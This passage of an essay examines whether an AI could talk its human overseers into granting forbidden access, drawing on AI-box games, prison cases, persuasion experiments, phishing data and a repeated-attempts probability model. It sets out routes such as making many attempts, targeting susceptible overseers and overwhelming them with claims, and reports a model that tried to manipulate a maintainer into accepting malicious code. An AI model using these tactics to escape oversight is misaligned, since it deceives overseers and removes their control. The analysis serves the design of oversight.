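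If that explanation is right, the rarity of escapes is weaker evidence of individual guards' resolve than the skill argument assumes, because it largely reflects locks, second signatures and the fear of dismissal. Vicky White could bypass those checks on her own authority, and the prisoner left through the door. An AI company that let one administrator grant internet access would be more like her jail that day than a normal prison. If the company divided that power, talking its way out might be as hard for an AI as it usually is for a prisoner, and the AI would then need either more than ordinary skill or another way out.

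Two further differences weaken the comparison. Another contributor to the forum discussion noted that psychologists talk to prisoners without holding the keys. Arenamontanus agreed that this would help, but replied that "freeing" an AI might mean running a program it had written or following advice that looked innocent, which people without keys could still do. Guards also know that a prisoner wants to get out, while staff mostly encounter an AI as a helpful tool.

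Parole boards are supposed to let prisoners argue that they are safe to release, and they sometimes believe people who go on to commit new crimes. Some decisions about AI are similar. One of Datawitch's readers observed that before a developer gives a new model access to the wider world, somebody has to read what it writes and judge whether giving it that access is safe. That person has to be open to persuasion, so she can't protect herself by resolving to refuse. She needs good evidence beyond the AI's own account of itself.

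### What success rate these cases support

The relevant success rate is the chance that a persuader of ordinary human skill gets a large request past a resolved overseer in a single attempt. The games and the prison cases make a rate of zero hard to defend. People who were certain they would refuse have given in to amateurs, and trained staff with a great deal to lose have committed serious crimes for prisoners. Someone who still defends a rate of exactly zero would have to say that none of these people was truly resolved. That would make the premise true by definition, and an employer would have no way of knowing which staff are resolved.

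The same evidence can't support a high success rate against real overseers. The eight wins in thirteen come from reported games between self-selected players, most of whom had little or nothing to lose. They are consistent with a rate of one in ten or one in ten thousand.

Evidence from prisons suggests a low success rate, but we can't tell how low because nobody counts the failed attempts. Suppose a prison has 1,000 inmates, and one member of staff a year does something seriously wrong for one of them. If every inmate makes one earnest attempt each month, that is one success in 12,000 attempts. If only ten inmates ever try, at the same pace, it is one in 120. The record of known successes would be the same in both cases, although the second rate is a hundred times the first. Each of those successes also took a long relationship, and it isn't clear whether to count that as one attempt or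 several hundred.

The skill view's claim that human persuaders "almost never" succeed against resolved people may well be true, at least for large requests and well-run institutions. But an AI might get a great many chances, and the claim supports the need for superhuman skill only if the AI gets few.

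## How persuasive AI systems have been measured to be

The AI-box games and the prison cases involved human persuaders in uncontrolled conditions. Researchers have tested AI persuaders much more carefully, with control groups and thousands of participants. Their results show fairly clearly how AI compares with skilled humans at changing opinions in a text chat, but they are much weaker evidence about whether an AI could get an overseer to grant something she should refuse.

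Many of these experiments measure a percentage-point effect, which is the average shift on a 0 to 100 agreement scale compared with a control group. If people who talk to a persuasive AI end up at 60 on average, and similar people who talk about something else end up at 50, the effect is 10 points. That average could come from everyone moving slightly, or from a few people moving a long way while the rest didn't move, so it doesn't mean that the AI won over one person in ten.

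### AI against expert persuaders

In the most thorough comparison with skilled humans, Hackenburg and colleagues ran four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. They registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to pick out the most striking results afterwards.

In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal, discussed it by text with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. Nobody told them whether the persuader was a human or an AI. The control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics. The persuasive AI systems moved people by about 13 points, and every group of humans did worse:

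| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random recruits | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm, and a typical one had already held about 10,000 such conversations. The debaters chose the topics, were paid for about eight hours of research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Even so, the debaters beat the random recruits by only 3.6 points, less than the AI's lead over the debaters.

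Forty-three of the debaters then came back for eight hours of coaching. They practised against the AI that had beaten them, saw how far each of their earlier conversations had shifted people, and could look up what the AI would have written at any point. Their persuasive effect rose by 1 point, which could easily be chance, and the AI still led by 4.1 points.

The AI was also better at winning over opponents. Of the people who began by opposing a proposal, 48 percent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to a human, depending on the group of human persuaders. These are success rates for changing policy opinions, but moving past the middle of a scale has no consequences for the person doing it, and some of these people presumably started just below the middle.

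So AI is probably already superhuman at changing strangers' opinions on public policy by text. Knowing the subject protected people only a little. The AI's lead over human persuaders was 5.4 points among people who knew a lot about the issue and 7.0 among those who knew less. An overseer's expertise in her own systems may therefore protect her less from persuasion than she expects.

### How much is skill and how much is volume

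The debaters' messages averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds each, while the AI's averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second. To test whether this mattered, the researchers made some of the AI systems in the second experiment write about 55 words at a time and wait about 92 seconds before replying. The restricted systems did as well as the coached debaters, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points and a margin of error of about 1.7 points either way.

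The AI's lead therefore came from how much it could write in the time available. The researchers think the extra words helped because they contained more factual claims. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the restricted version made about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89 percent of the variation in average persuasive effect. The claims didn't have to be true, since counting only the accurate ones predicted the effect less well, and participants were hardly more likely to suspect a persuader of making things up when more of its claims were false.

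The number of claims can't be the whole explanation, because the coached debaters tied with the restricted AI while making fewer than half as many claims. Coaching had raised their count by 1.6 claims, or 54 percent, to between four and five per conversation. The humans therefore seem to have been more persuasive per claim. The restriction also changed length and speed together, so the experiment can't show which mattered more.

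In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested 19 models on 76,977 people in Britain. Of the eight approaches they told the models to use, focusing on facts and evidence was the most persuasive. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) also told newer models to focus on facts and evidence. This made some models more persuasive but made OpenAI's noticeably less persuasive.

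Chen and colleagues also compared AI with political advertising. They tested seven models in two experiments with 19,145 Americans, and the first experiment compared four of those models with a campaign video. Talking to an AI raised the share of people in favour of cheaper college tuition for illegal immigrants by about 20 percentage points, while the video raised it by 13.5. Anthropic's models did best and xAI's did worst, though even xAI's beat the video. But the video lasted a minute at most, enough for perhaps 150 spoken words, and a typical chatbot wrote 614, so volume may again explain part of the difference.

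Making models larger seems to increase their persuasiveness less than one might expect. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues estimated that a tenfold increase in training computation adds about 1.6 points. Two versions of the same OpenAI model, differing only in the later stages of training, were 3.5 points apart. Training models specifically to persuade also helped, but it made them less accurate. Giving a model personal information about its listener added less than half a point, which supports the ladder author's doubts about tailoring messages to individuals. These models date from early 2025 or before, so the estimates are a weak guide to the systems of late 2026.

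Writing a lot helps an AI only if somebody reads it. Participants in the experiments were paid and stayed in the chat for a quarter of an hour, but an engineer with thirty requests to approve may read only the first two lines of each. That would remove most of the advantage the experiments found, but she would also be approving requests she hadn't examined, so the AI would hardly need to persuade her.

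### How long the effects last

In September 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again, and 2,782 people from the first three experiments rated the same proposals five to ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had found slower fading over a shorter period, with 36 to 42 percent of one model's effect left after a month.

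The fading of persuasion's effects is a serious problem for a political campaign because the election may be months away. It matters much less when an overseer can grant access immediately, since any change of mind would come too late. It would matter more where approval is slow, for instance if a committee meets next month or the overseer has to renew an exception every quarter.

An AI that works with an overseer every day could also renew the effect. The researchers leave open whether repeated conversations would sustain or strengthen it. Another experiment gives some evidence that repetition can work against the AI.

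### Misleading advice and whether people learn to distrust it

In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid people for correct answers on a ten-question quiz. A chat partner, either a human or Claude 3.5 Sonnet (a 2024 Anthropic model), tried to steer them towards a right or a wrong answer. The human persuaders were also paid when they succeeded. The quiz takers knew that their partner might be an AI and might not be helpful, which is a mild version of the warning an overseer would have.

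Overall, people gave the answer Claude argued for 67.5 percent of the time, compared with 59.9 percent for human persuaders. When the persuader argued for a wrong answer, the figures were 45.7 and 35.4 percent. People who took the quiz alone got about 70 percent of the questions right. Claude's misleading arguments lowered that to 55 percent, so they changed the outcome in about 15 cases out of 100. Attributing every wrong answer to Claude would overstate its effect about threefold, because people would have gotten many of those questions wrong without it. A second model, DeepSeek v3, was better than the humans at misleading people but no better overall.

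Claude's lead started at about 13 points on the first question and shrank by about a point with each later question, while the humans' performance stayed level. The decline came mainly from questions on which Claude argued for the wrong answer. People who had remained confident of the right answer while Claude argued against it had caught it being wrong, and they were less likely to follow its advice later.

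People may never become suspicious of an AI that gives wrong advice if they can't tell that the advice is wrong. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people discussed five reasoning questions with an adviser. Participants who learned the correct answer after each discussion came to follow a reliable AI 67 percent of the time and one that was always wrong only 21 percent. Without that feedback, the AI that was always wrong persuaded people 48 percent of the time, no less often than the one that was always right. In a later experiment that included human advisers, people followed the AI 83 percent of the time and the humans 65 percent.

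An overseer is often closer to the version without feedback. If an agent gives her a false reason for needing access to a database, and she grants it and nothing breaks, she has no occasion to find out that the reason was false, so the agent's record will look good to her whether or not it has been honest.

*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment on how sophisticated manipulation needs to be. In it, 233 people made hypothetical decisions about money or personal conflicts with the help of an AI assistant. Some assistants were neutral, some had a hidden aim of steering people towards a bad option, and some had the hidden aim plus a set of established psychological techniques. People moved to a harmful choice in about 60 percent of the financial cases and 42 percent of the personal conflicts when the assistant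 had a hidden aim, compared with roughly a third and 13 percent when it was neutral. Adding the psychological techniques made almost no difference.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) found something similar on a larger scale, with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. In conversations about public policy, telling the model to use manipulative methods raised the share of its messages that contained them from about 9 to 30 percent, but the instructed model was no more effective than one given only a covert goal. In the financial and health conversations, the instruction did make the model more effective on some measures.

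This somewhat supports the view that ordinary manipulation could be enough, since the extra technique often added nothing. But the people in Sabour and colleagues' experiment had no reason to resist. They believed the assistant was there to help, and most still described it as helpful afterwards. They also weren't risking their own money. The results show that an AI doesn't need much cunning to mislead a trusting person about a choice she is free to make, but not how well it would do with somebody who has orders to refuse.

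### From opinions to actions

An AI seeking access has to get an overseer to act, and changing the overseer's opinion may not be enough. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) studied 14,779 people in Britain who could sign real petitions with their own names and email addresses. A conversation of about seven minutes with an AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another.

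The versions of the AI that changed opinions most did not get the most signatures. Concentrating on facts about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions, but it increased signing the least. The volume of information may therefore explain AI's lead in the opinion experiments but not how well it gets people to act. A company that tested its models only on opinions could also misjudge which was best at getting people to act.

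The AI changed opinions mostly among people who didn't yet support the cause, but it increased petition signing mostly among those who already did. An engineer who thinks a restriction is pointless is like a supporter who hasn't signed yet, so an AI might get her to lift the restriction without changing her mind. A security administrator who believes in the restriction is more like an opponent, and the petition results give less reason to expect that an AI could get him to lift it.

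In the fourth experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, each participant could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a professional canvasser from a firm that had raised money for that charity for years. Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence, more than three times the canvassers' increase of about 7 pence. About four and a half months later, when participants received another £1 and the same choice, neither effect was detectable.

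Much of the AI's lead came from larger gifts. The share of people who gave anything was only 6 percentage points higher with the AI than with the canvassers. The 6-point lead is the more relevant comparison for an overseer who must approve or refuse a request, because her decision is more like whether to give than how much. The ability to get larger gifts might still help an AI if it could persuade her to grant more access than she had intended.

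Some experiments have tested whether AI can get people to do things closer to what it might want from an overseer. *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information* (2025) describes a trial of how much personal information chatbots could get people to disclose, in which 502 people each talked to one of twelve chatbots. Such disclosure resembles a breach of confidentiality at work, except that the information was the participants' own to give away. In Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues' *LLM Wardens* (2026), AI assistants with hidden aims achieved those aims with lay participants 65 percent of the time across four simulated decisions, one of which concerned access to files, although the participants had no employer's rule to enforce.

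### Professionals checking an AI's work

In the study that comes closest to oversight, the participants' task included checking what the AI told them. Walsh's *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users* describes this research, by Kate Kellogg, Steven Randazzo, Hila Lifshitz and others, on 72 employees of Boston Consulting Group. The consultants used GPT-4, an OpenAI model released in 2023, to decide which of a fictional company's clothing brands deserved investment. The researchers recorded all 4,339 prompts, about 60 per person, and examined what happened when a consultant questioned an answer.

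GPT-4 often defended its original answer, even when it was wrong, and argued harder as the consultant pushed back. It supplied more figures and became warmer and more apologetic, but kept its conclusion. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?*, a summary of the same research, adds that it sent large amounts of unrequested data and analysis. This is another case of an AI producing a high volume of material, although GPT-4 had not been asked to persuade anyone. The researchers attribute its behaviour to training that rewards being engaging.

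An overseer would normally check a doubtful claim by asking questions, but if she asks the AI itself, each question gives it another opportunity to persuade her. An ordinary model already displayed this behaviour, so an AI with an aim of its own wouldn't have to invent it.

How much harm this did is less clear. Walsh quotes Randazzo's view that people can be persuaded or worn down, but gives no figure for how many consultants accepted a wrong answer after challenging it. GPT-4 is also several generations old, and newer models may concede mistakes more readily or defend them more skilfully. The consultants were also choosing a brand, which they were entitled to do, and GPT-4 was defending a recommendation, not asking them to give it anything.

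### Why these figures don't give a success rate

None of these experiments tested whether an AI could persuade a forewarned person to break a rule of her job. Such a person knows that she is dealing with an AI that may try to mislead her, has been told to refuse, and could be fired if she doesn't. The participants closest to being forewarned were quiz takers who knew that their partner might be unhelpful, and they risked losing only a small payment.

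The average shift in opinion an AI produces isn't enough to work out how often it would succeed with overseers. Suppose each of 1,000 overseers has some willingness to grant a forbidden request, on a scale from 0 to 100, and grants it only if that willingness rises above 50. An AI raises everyone's willingness by 13 points. If they all start at 5, they end at 18 and nobody grants the request. If 30 of them start at 40 instead, those 30 end at 53 and grant it, a success rate of 3 percent. The average shift is 13 points in both cases. The success rate depends on how many people start close to the threshold, which surveys about housing or immigration policy don't measure.

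The experimental figures are probably an upper limit for requests that the overseer recognises as dangerous, since breaking a rule is harder than changing an opinion or giving away 20 pence. But the experiments leave out months of contact with the overseer and the chance to make a large request look routine, both of which could help an AI at work exceed these figures.

Ethics explains part of the gap. Akbulut and colleagues note that researchers can't justify causing real harm to the people they study, so they used small bonuses, invented investment funds and fictitious food supplements. An employer could run a more realistic test by having an AI ask staff for forbidden access to a dummy system, where saying yes would do no damage. Even then, a low success rate would be hard to measure. If 100 people all refused, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 percent, at 95 percent confidence.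 Showing that it was below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 independent attempts without a success.

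## The argument that many ordinary attempts are enough

An AI that loses almost every conversation could still get what it wants if it has enough conversations. The view that ordinary manipulation would be enough has five premises:

1. A persuader of ordinary skill has some chance, however small, of getting an overseer to grant the request.
2. The AI can make many attempts.
3. The attempts are roughly independent, so a refusal from one overseer doesn't make the next refusal more likely.
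4. A failed attempt costs the AI nothing.
5. One success is enough.

If all five are true, the AI will probably succeed eventually, even if it isn't an unusually good persuader. The first three determine how far many attempts can make up for a lack of skill. The last two depend on what staff do after refusing and on how much a single person can grant.

### Early versions

The pseudonymous essayist Gwern made an early version of the argument in a comment on Tuxedage's January 2013 report of his first defeat in the AI-box game. Readers were discussing whether Yudkowsky's defeats showed that he had no special power of persuasion. Gwern thought it hardly mattered whether a persuader won most of the time. If an AI has a 1 percent chance of talking someone into switching off its restrictions, the arrangement is at most 99 percent secure, however many other protections the engineers add.

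Another commenter replied that the total risk also depends on how often the AI tries. A prisoner who faces execution for a failed escape might not attempt one at odds of 1 in 100, and designers might build an AI that avoids such gambles. Gwern answered that people have escaped from North Korean prison camps at roughly those odds, and that a 1 percent chance is worth taking if it is the best option. The commenter finally suggested giving the AI a good alternative to escaping.

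That reply is sensible, but it doesn't refute Gwern's point about a single attempt. Gwern didn't consider what happens if the AI can try again, in which case 1 percent is only the risk after the first attempt.

People who work on software security reason similarly. The programmer Willison (2025) writes that in this field "99% is a failing grade", because an attacker will find whatever gets through the other 1 percent of the time. But a human overseer may remember the last request, whereas a program generally responds to the thousandth attack as it did to the first. Attackers can also often practise on their own copy of a program, which an AI can't do with its overseer.

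*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* describes an AI that concentrates on the human allies who make progress and learns from its early results where to try next. According to the essay, the AI would also be patient, as Lenin was during the years of failure before a war gave him his opportunity. One reader found it plausible that a likeable AI of no great intelligence could get several talented people to work together for it. But the same reader noted that the most useful recruits, such as engineers and security experts, seem surprisingly resistant to becoming attached to chatbots. If so, the people who control access may be harder to win over than the public.

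### How number makes up for skill

Let p be the success rate of one attempt and n the number of attempts. A single attempt fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, all n of them fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) derives the same formula for AI models that get several tries at a problem.

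An AI that succeeds in 1 percent of its attempts has a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. It would average one success per 100 attempts, but some sets of 100 would include two or three successes and more than a third would include none. With 500 attempts, the chance of at least one success rises to 99 percent.

| Success rate per attempt | Chance of a success in 100 attempts | Attempts needed for an even chance | Attempts needed for a 99 percent chance |
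|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | over 99.9% | 7 | 44 |
| 1% | 63% | 69 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 10% | 693 | 4,603 |
| 0.01% | 1% | 6,932 | 46,050 |

If an AI's chance of success per attempt, p, is low, it needs about 0.69/p attempts for an even chance of succeeding at least once. An AI with a tenth of the success rate therefore needs about ten times as many attempts. A persuader who succeeds one time in ten and has seven conversations has about the same chance of at least one success as a persuader who succeeds one time in a thousand and has 693.

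Making many attempts helps little when p, the chance that each one succeeds, is far smaller than 1/n, where n is the number of attempts. If the success rate is one in a billion, 10,000 attempts have a total chance of one in 100,000, which most people would treat as zero. Defenders of the view that an AI would need superhuman persuasion can therefore accept that an ordinary persuader might succeed, as long as they claim the success rate is too low for any AI to make enough attempts. Only a much better persuader could then raise the rate to a level where repeated attempts would help.

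The evidence from games and prisons doesn't show which case applies to a large request. The prison figures fit success rates of both one in 120 and one in 12,000, depending on how many prisoners try. Over 1,000 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is nearly 100 percent at the first rate and 8 percent at the second.

### Whether the success rate is above zero

For small requests, the first premise is easy to accept. Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI could get people to give away more of their own money, though only from a £1 bonus. A consumer complaint is a closer parallel to a request at work, because somebody at a company reads it and grants or refuses it. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) cites an analysis by Shin and Kim that covered more than 780,000 complaints and included a test with 210 participants. Complaints written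 by AI got a favourable outcome 42.9 percent of the time, compared with 36.4 percent for those written by people. Companies often grant such requests anyway, so this modest improvement is weak evidence about requests they are supposed to refuse.

For large requests, the games and the prison cases make it hard to defend a success rate of exactly zero. The premise requires only that some overseers can be persuaded, which is less than people tend to assume when they imagine themselves as the gatekeeper. Before losing to pinkgothic, one gatekeeper had ruled out a human win, but gave a real AI a 25 percent chance against him and an 80 percent chance against an average person. One reader of the logs was sure he would never have done what the gatekeeper did, but thought that "someone would". An organisation with hundreds of overseers has to worry about that person, though each overseer may be right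 to feel confident.

Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that if AI systems really out-persuade the best humans, then campaigns and intelligence agencies around the world have an extraordinary tool, and we should be able to see it working. Tadepalli finds no evidence of this outside studies. That is a good reason to expect the effects measured in experiments to be smaller in ordinary life. But it applies only to effects large enough for outsiders to notice, such as swings in public opinion. If an AI could talk one administrator in a thousand into making an unwise exception, hardly anyone would hear about it.

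At least one AI is known to have tried something similar on a real person. The British government's AI Security Institute reports in *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) that during one of its own cybersecurity tests, a model went beyond its instructions and tried to manipulate the maintainer of an open-source software project into accepting malicious code. A maintainer decides which changes go into a program, roughly as an overseer decides what an agent can access. The case shows that such attempts can happen without anyone asking for them, but we can't tell from one case how often they would succeed.

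### How many attempts an AI could make

Most of an AI's conversations are not attempts, because most of the people it talks to can't grant what it wants. Suppose a company has 2,000 employees who use an AI agent, and 40 of them can grant it internet access. The agent may hold tens of thousands of conversations a week, but only those 40 people are worth persuading. If it asks each of them once, with a success rate of one in a thousand, its chance of getting access is about 4 percent. If it asks each of them every week for a year, it makes 2,080 attempts, and the formula gives 88 percent. The second figure is right only if each repeated request to the same person is as likely to succeed as the first, regardless of earlier refusals.

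The number of attempts also depends on the share of conversations in which the AI tries. An AI might ask for forbidden access in one of every 100,000 conversations. A tester who watched 1,000 conversations would have about a 1 percent chance of seeing it happen. A company that held a million conversations a year would face about ten attempts. If each attempt had a 1 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one would succeed that year would be almost 10 percent.

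*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) describes a way to estimate such risks before a model is widely used. The researchers measure how likely the model is to produce a bad response to each of a limited set of queries, then extrapolate to the much larger number it will receive later, because nobody could test billions of queries directly. The method assumes that later queries will resemble the earlier ones, and this assumption could be badly wrong for an AI that waits for an unusually good opportunity.

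### Whether the attempts are independent

The third premise is the weakest of the first three. The formula treats attempts as independent and equally likely to succeed, but overseers differ from one another, remember earlier requests and share an employer.

Suppose that ten of 100 overseers would each grant a certain request 10 percent of the time, and the other 90 would never grant it. The average success rate is 1 percent. If the AI asks all 100 once, its chance of at least one success is 65 percent, slightly more than the 63 percent it would have if every overseer had a 1 percent chance of agreeing. If it instead picks one overseer at random and asks her 100 times, its chance is only about 10 percent, because nine times out of ten it has picked somebody who will never agree.

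The second result follows from Jensen's inequality. As p increases, the chance of at least one success in n tries rises steeply and then levels off near 100 percent. For any curve of that shape, the average of its values is lower than its value at the average p. Differences between people therefore lower the AI's overall chance of success when it keeps asking the same person, but not when it asks many people once each.

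Schaeffer and colleagues show how large the effect can be, using data from AI models' repeated tries at 128 maths problems and from repeated efforts to get models to answer 159 harmful prompts that they should have refused. Results on each single problem or prompt improved about as fast as the formula predicts. The average over the whole set improved much more slowly, because a few items had extremely low success rates and still failed after a great many tries. For example, if success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 2 percent, 500 tries per target produce at least one success for 90 percent of targets on average. If every target had a rate of exactly 1 percent, that figure would be 99 percent. Researchers got one small model to answer every harmful prompt, and its results showed no such slowdown.

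Unlike a maths problem, an overseer remembers earlier attempts, which could help or hurt the AI. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Claude became less persuasive as the quiz went on, but the human persuaders did not. Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, reports a longer test with 3,160 participants, some of whom used a chatbot that quietly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, this had shifted support for the policy by only about 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points for a single openly persuasive conversation.

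Kalla's result counts against the idea that small efforts add up when an AI repeats them on one person. It applies less directly to an agent at work, which can ask for access whenever a task gives it a reason, whereas Kalla's chatbot had to wait for its users to raise the subject. Most of the prison employees who helped inmates did so after months or years of contact, so familiarity can also increase the success rate. Either way, the 2,080 requests to 40 administrators are not independent, and they may be equivalent to only a little more than 40 independent attempts.

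Dependence between different people can matter even more. In an extreme case, a company might have a 1 percent chance of a weakness shared by all its staff, such as an official guide that wrongly describes a dangerous permission as harmless. Everyone grants the request if the weakness is present, and nobody does otherwise. A single attempt then has a 1 percent chance of success, as in the earlier examples, but the chance that at least one of 500 attempts succeeds is also 1 percent, because if the first overseer refuses, all the others will too.

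Real companies fall somewhere between this case and full independence. People who had the same training and read the same manual tend to make the same mistakes, but some will still be more tired or more trusting than others. An AI that uses the same argument on everyone also makes its attempts less independent. Shared weaknesses offer less protection when a model works for many companies. If each of 100 companies has an independent 1 percent chance of having the fatal guide, the chance that at least one has it is again 63 percent.

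Employers can use dependence to their advantage by giving all their staff the same warning. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), researchers told some people beforehand that a chatbot intended to persuade them. The warning reduced the chatbot's effect by an estimated 2 points or more on each of the 60 British policy questions tested. The researchers had chosen questions on which earlier chatbots had been especially persuasive, so there was plenty of persuasion to reduce. If a warning at work cut an AI's success rate per attempt from 1 percent to half a percent, the chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts would fall from 63 to 39 percent. The AI could make up the difference by trying twice as often, as long as nobody stopped it.

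### Learning from failures and choosing targets

An AI that kept a record of its failures could improve, so its success rate need not stay constant, as assumed so far. Suppose the rate starts at 0.1 percent and rises by 0.1 percentage points after every 100 attempts. Over 500 attempts, the AI would have a 78 percent chance of succeeding at least once, compared with 39 percent if its rate had stayed at 0.1 percent. The attempts are no longer independent, but here the dependence raises the AI's chance of success.

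An AI could gain more by choosing whom to ask, even if its arguments were no better. If 20 of 1,000 overseers would each grant a request 10 percent of the time and the rest never would, 20 attempts on people picked at random would have about a 4 percent chance of at least one success. Asking each of the 20 susceptible overseers once would raise that chance to about 88 percent.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, found that a small language model could learn to pick out people in this way. They trained it to earn approval from simulated users played by other AI models. In one setting it acted as a therapist, and some users would approve if it encouraged their harmful impulses. Even when only 2 percent of users were susceptible, the model learned to recognise them from clues in their background. It encouraged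 those users and behaved properly with nearly everyone else. On standard tests for flattery and toxic language, the manipulative models often did no worse than before training.

The task was easier than it would be in a workplace. The researchers had another AI write background details implying that the susceptible users were gullible or overdependent on the therapist. An engineer's messages might contain no such clue about her attitude to security rules. The model also learned from many simulated conversations during training, whereas an AI that had to learn from real refusals would leave a record of them. And it earned approval by telling people what they wanted to hear, which is much easier than getting them to disobey orders.

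Still, the result weakens the defence that only a few employees are susceptible. It is also relevant to how ordinary training might unintentionally raise p. If developers reward a model for pleasing its users, it may learn ways to influence them.

### Rare effects across very many users

Chatbots have so many users that even very rare reactions involve large numbers of people. In *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI estimates that in a given week, about 0.07 percent of active users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, about 0.15 percent have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and about 0.15 percent may have an unusual emotional attachment to the chatbot. These groups overlap. With 800 million weekly users, 0.15 percent is 1.2 million people.

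OpenAI warns that such conversations are hard to detect and that small differences in method can change the estimates considerably. The estimates also count people in a certain condition, not people who did something a chatbot asked, so even perfect estimates wouldn't be success rates. Many of these people were presumably ill or lonely before they used the chatbot. An unusually attached user might be more willing to grant a chatbot's request, but the figures don't include any requests.

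Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, come closer to measuring influence. They used AI models to classify 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025, looking for those that could distort a user's view of reality, for instance because Claude confirmed a delusion. Severe cases made up 0.076 percent, or about one conversation in 1,300.

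They also looked for signs that harm had followed. In 0.048 percent of conversations, a user seemed to have adopted a distorted belief. In 0.018 percent, a user seemed to have acted against their own values, for example by sending a message Claude had written and then regretting it. The researchers think the true figures are probably higher, since people who regret following a chatbot's advice may never return to say so. For a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day, 0.018 percent would be 18,000 cases.

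Using 0.018 percent as p in the formula would be a mistake. Claude wasn't trying to get these people to do anything. Most often, the users wanted confirmation of what they already believed, and Claude went along. An AI with a goal of its own might have much more influence than one that agrees too readily. On the other hand, the users were members of the public dealing with their own lives, and no employer had told them to refuse. Moderate or severe risk of distorted beliefs or actions was most common in conversations about relationships, at around 8 percent, and was below 1 percent in software development, where many overseers of AI agents work.

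The formula also holds only if the conversations are independent. If each conversation carried a separate risk of 0.018 percent, someone who had 200 conversations would have about a 3.5 percent chance of acting against their values at least once. The real cases probably cluster among fewer people, because signs of harm were more common among users who depended heavily on the chatbot or treated it as an authority. Sharma and colleagues analyzed each conversation separately, so they couldn't tell how many cases involved the same person.

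One of their findings gives some real-world support to the experiment with simulated users. When people rated their conversations, they gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to those with a moderate or severe risk of distortion. A developer who trained a model on those ratings could end up rewarding the same kind of behaviour Williams and colleagues' model learned to save for its most susceptible users.

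## What happens when whole workforces are tested again and again

Phishing means sending deceptive messages to get people to open a harmful link or file, or to give away a password. Many employers send fake phishing emails to their own staff and record who falls for them. These tests provide the best available data on many weak attempts at persuasion, because employers repeatedly try to get thousands of people to do something they have been warned against. The tests also take place during ordinary work, and staff can't tell which emails are tests.

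### Eight emails in fifteen months

The most useful test of the formula for repeated attempts took place at a company with more than 56,000 employees in logistics, finance, transport and IT. *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021) describes how the company sent eight different fake emails to each of 14,733 employees between July 2019 and October 2020. Employees knew that the company sometimes ran such exercises, but not that researchers were studying this one.

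Employees clicked on 5.67 percent of the test emails. For 4.14 percent of the emails, they went on to take a dangerous action, such as entering a password or letting an attached file run its code. By the end, 32.1 percent of employees had clicked at least once and 25.4 percent had taken at least one dangerous action.

If the eight emails were independent attempts, equally likely to work on everyone, an employee's chance of clicking at least once would be 1 − (1 − 0.0567)⁸, or 37.3 percent. The same calculation gives 28.7 percent for dangerous actions. Both figures are somewhat too high, mainly because some people fell for several emails, so the same number of failures involved fewer people. Under these assumptions, about 1,055 employees would have clicked two or more times, but 1,448 did.

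The experiment itself created some of these differences, because two thirds of the employees saw warnings on the fake emails and were much less likely to click. Applying the formula separately to each group (no warning, short warning, detailed warning) and averaging the results gives about 35.4 percent. So the warnings explain almost two percentage points of the formula's five-point overestimate, and lasting differences between people probably explain most of the rest.

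Two other studies show the same pattern. In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues followed 19,789 staff of UC San Diego Health, a large healthcare provider, through eight monthly tests in 2023. In *Sustaining Cyber Awareness*, Tóth, Dubniczky and colleagues (2025) spent a year following about 1,300 staff at 20 European companies with the same owner.

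| Workplace and outcome | Emails per person | Rate per email | Predicted share falling at least once | Actual share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lain and colleagues, clicks | 8 | 5.67% | 37.3% | 32.1% |
| Lain and colleagues, dangerous actions | 8 | 4.14% | 28.7% | 25.4% |
| Ho and colleagues, clicks | about 7.5 | 12.7% | 64% | 56% |
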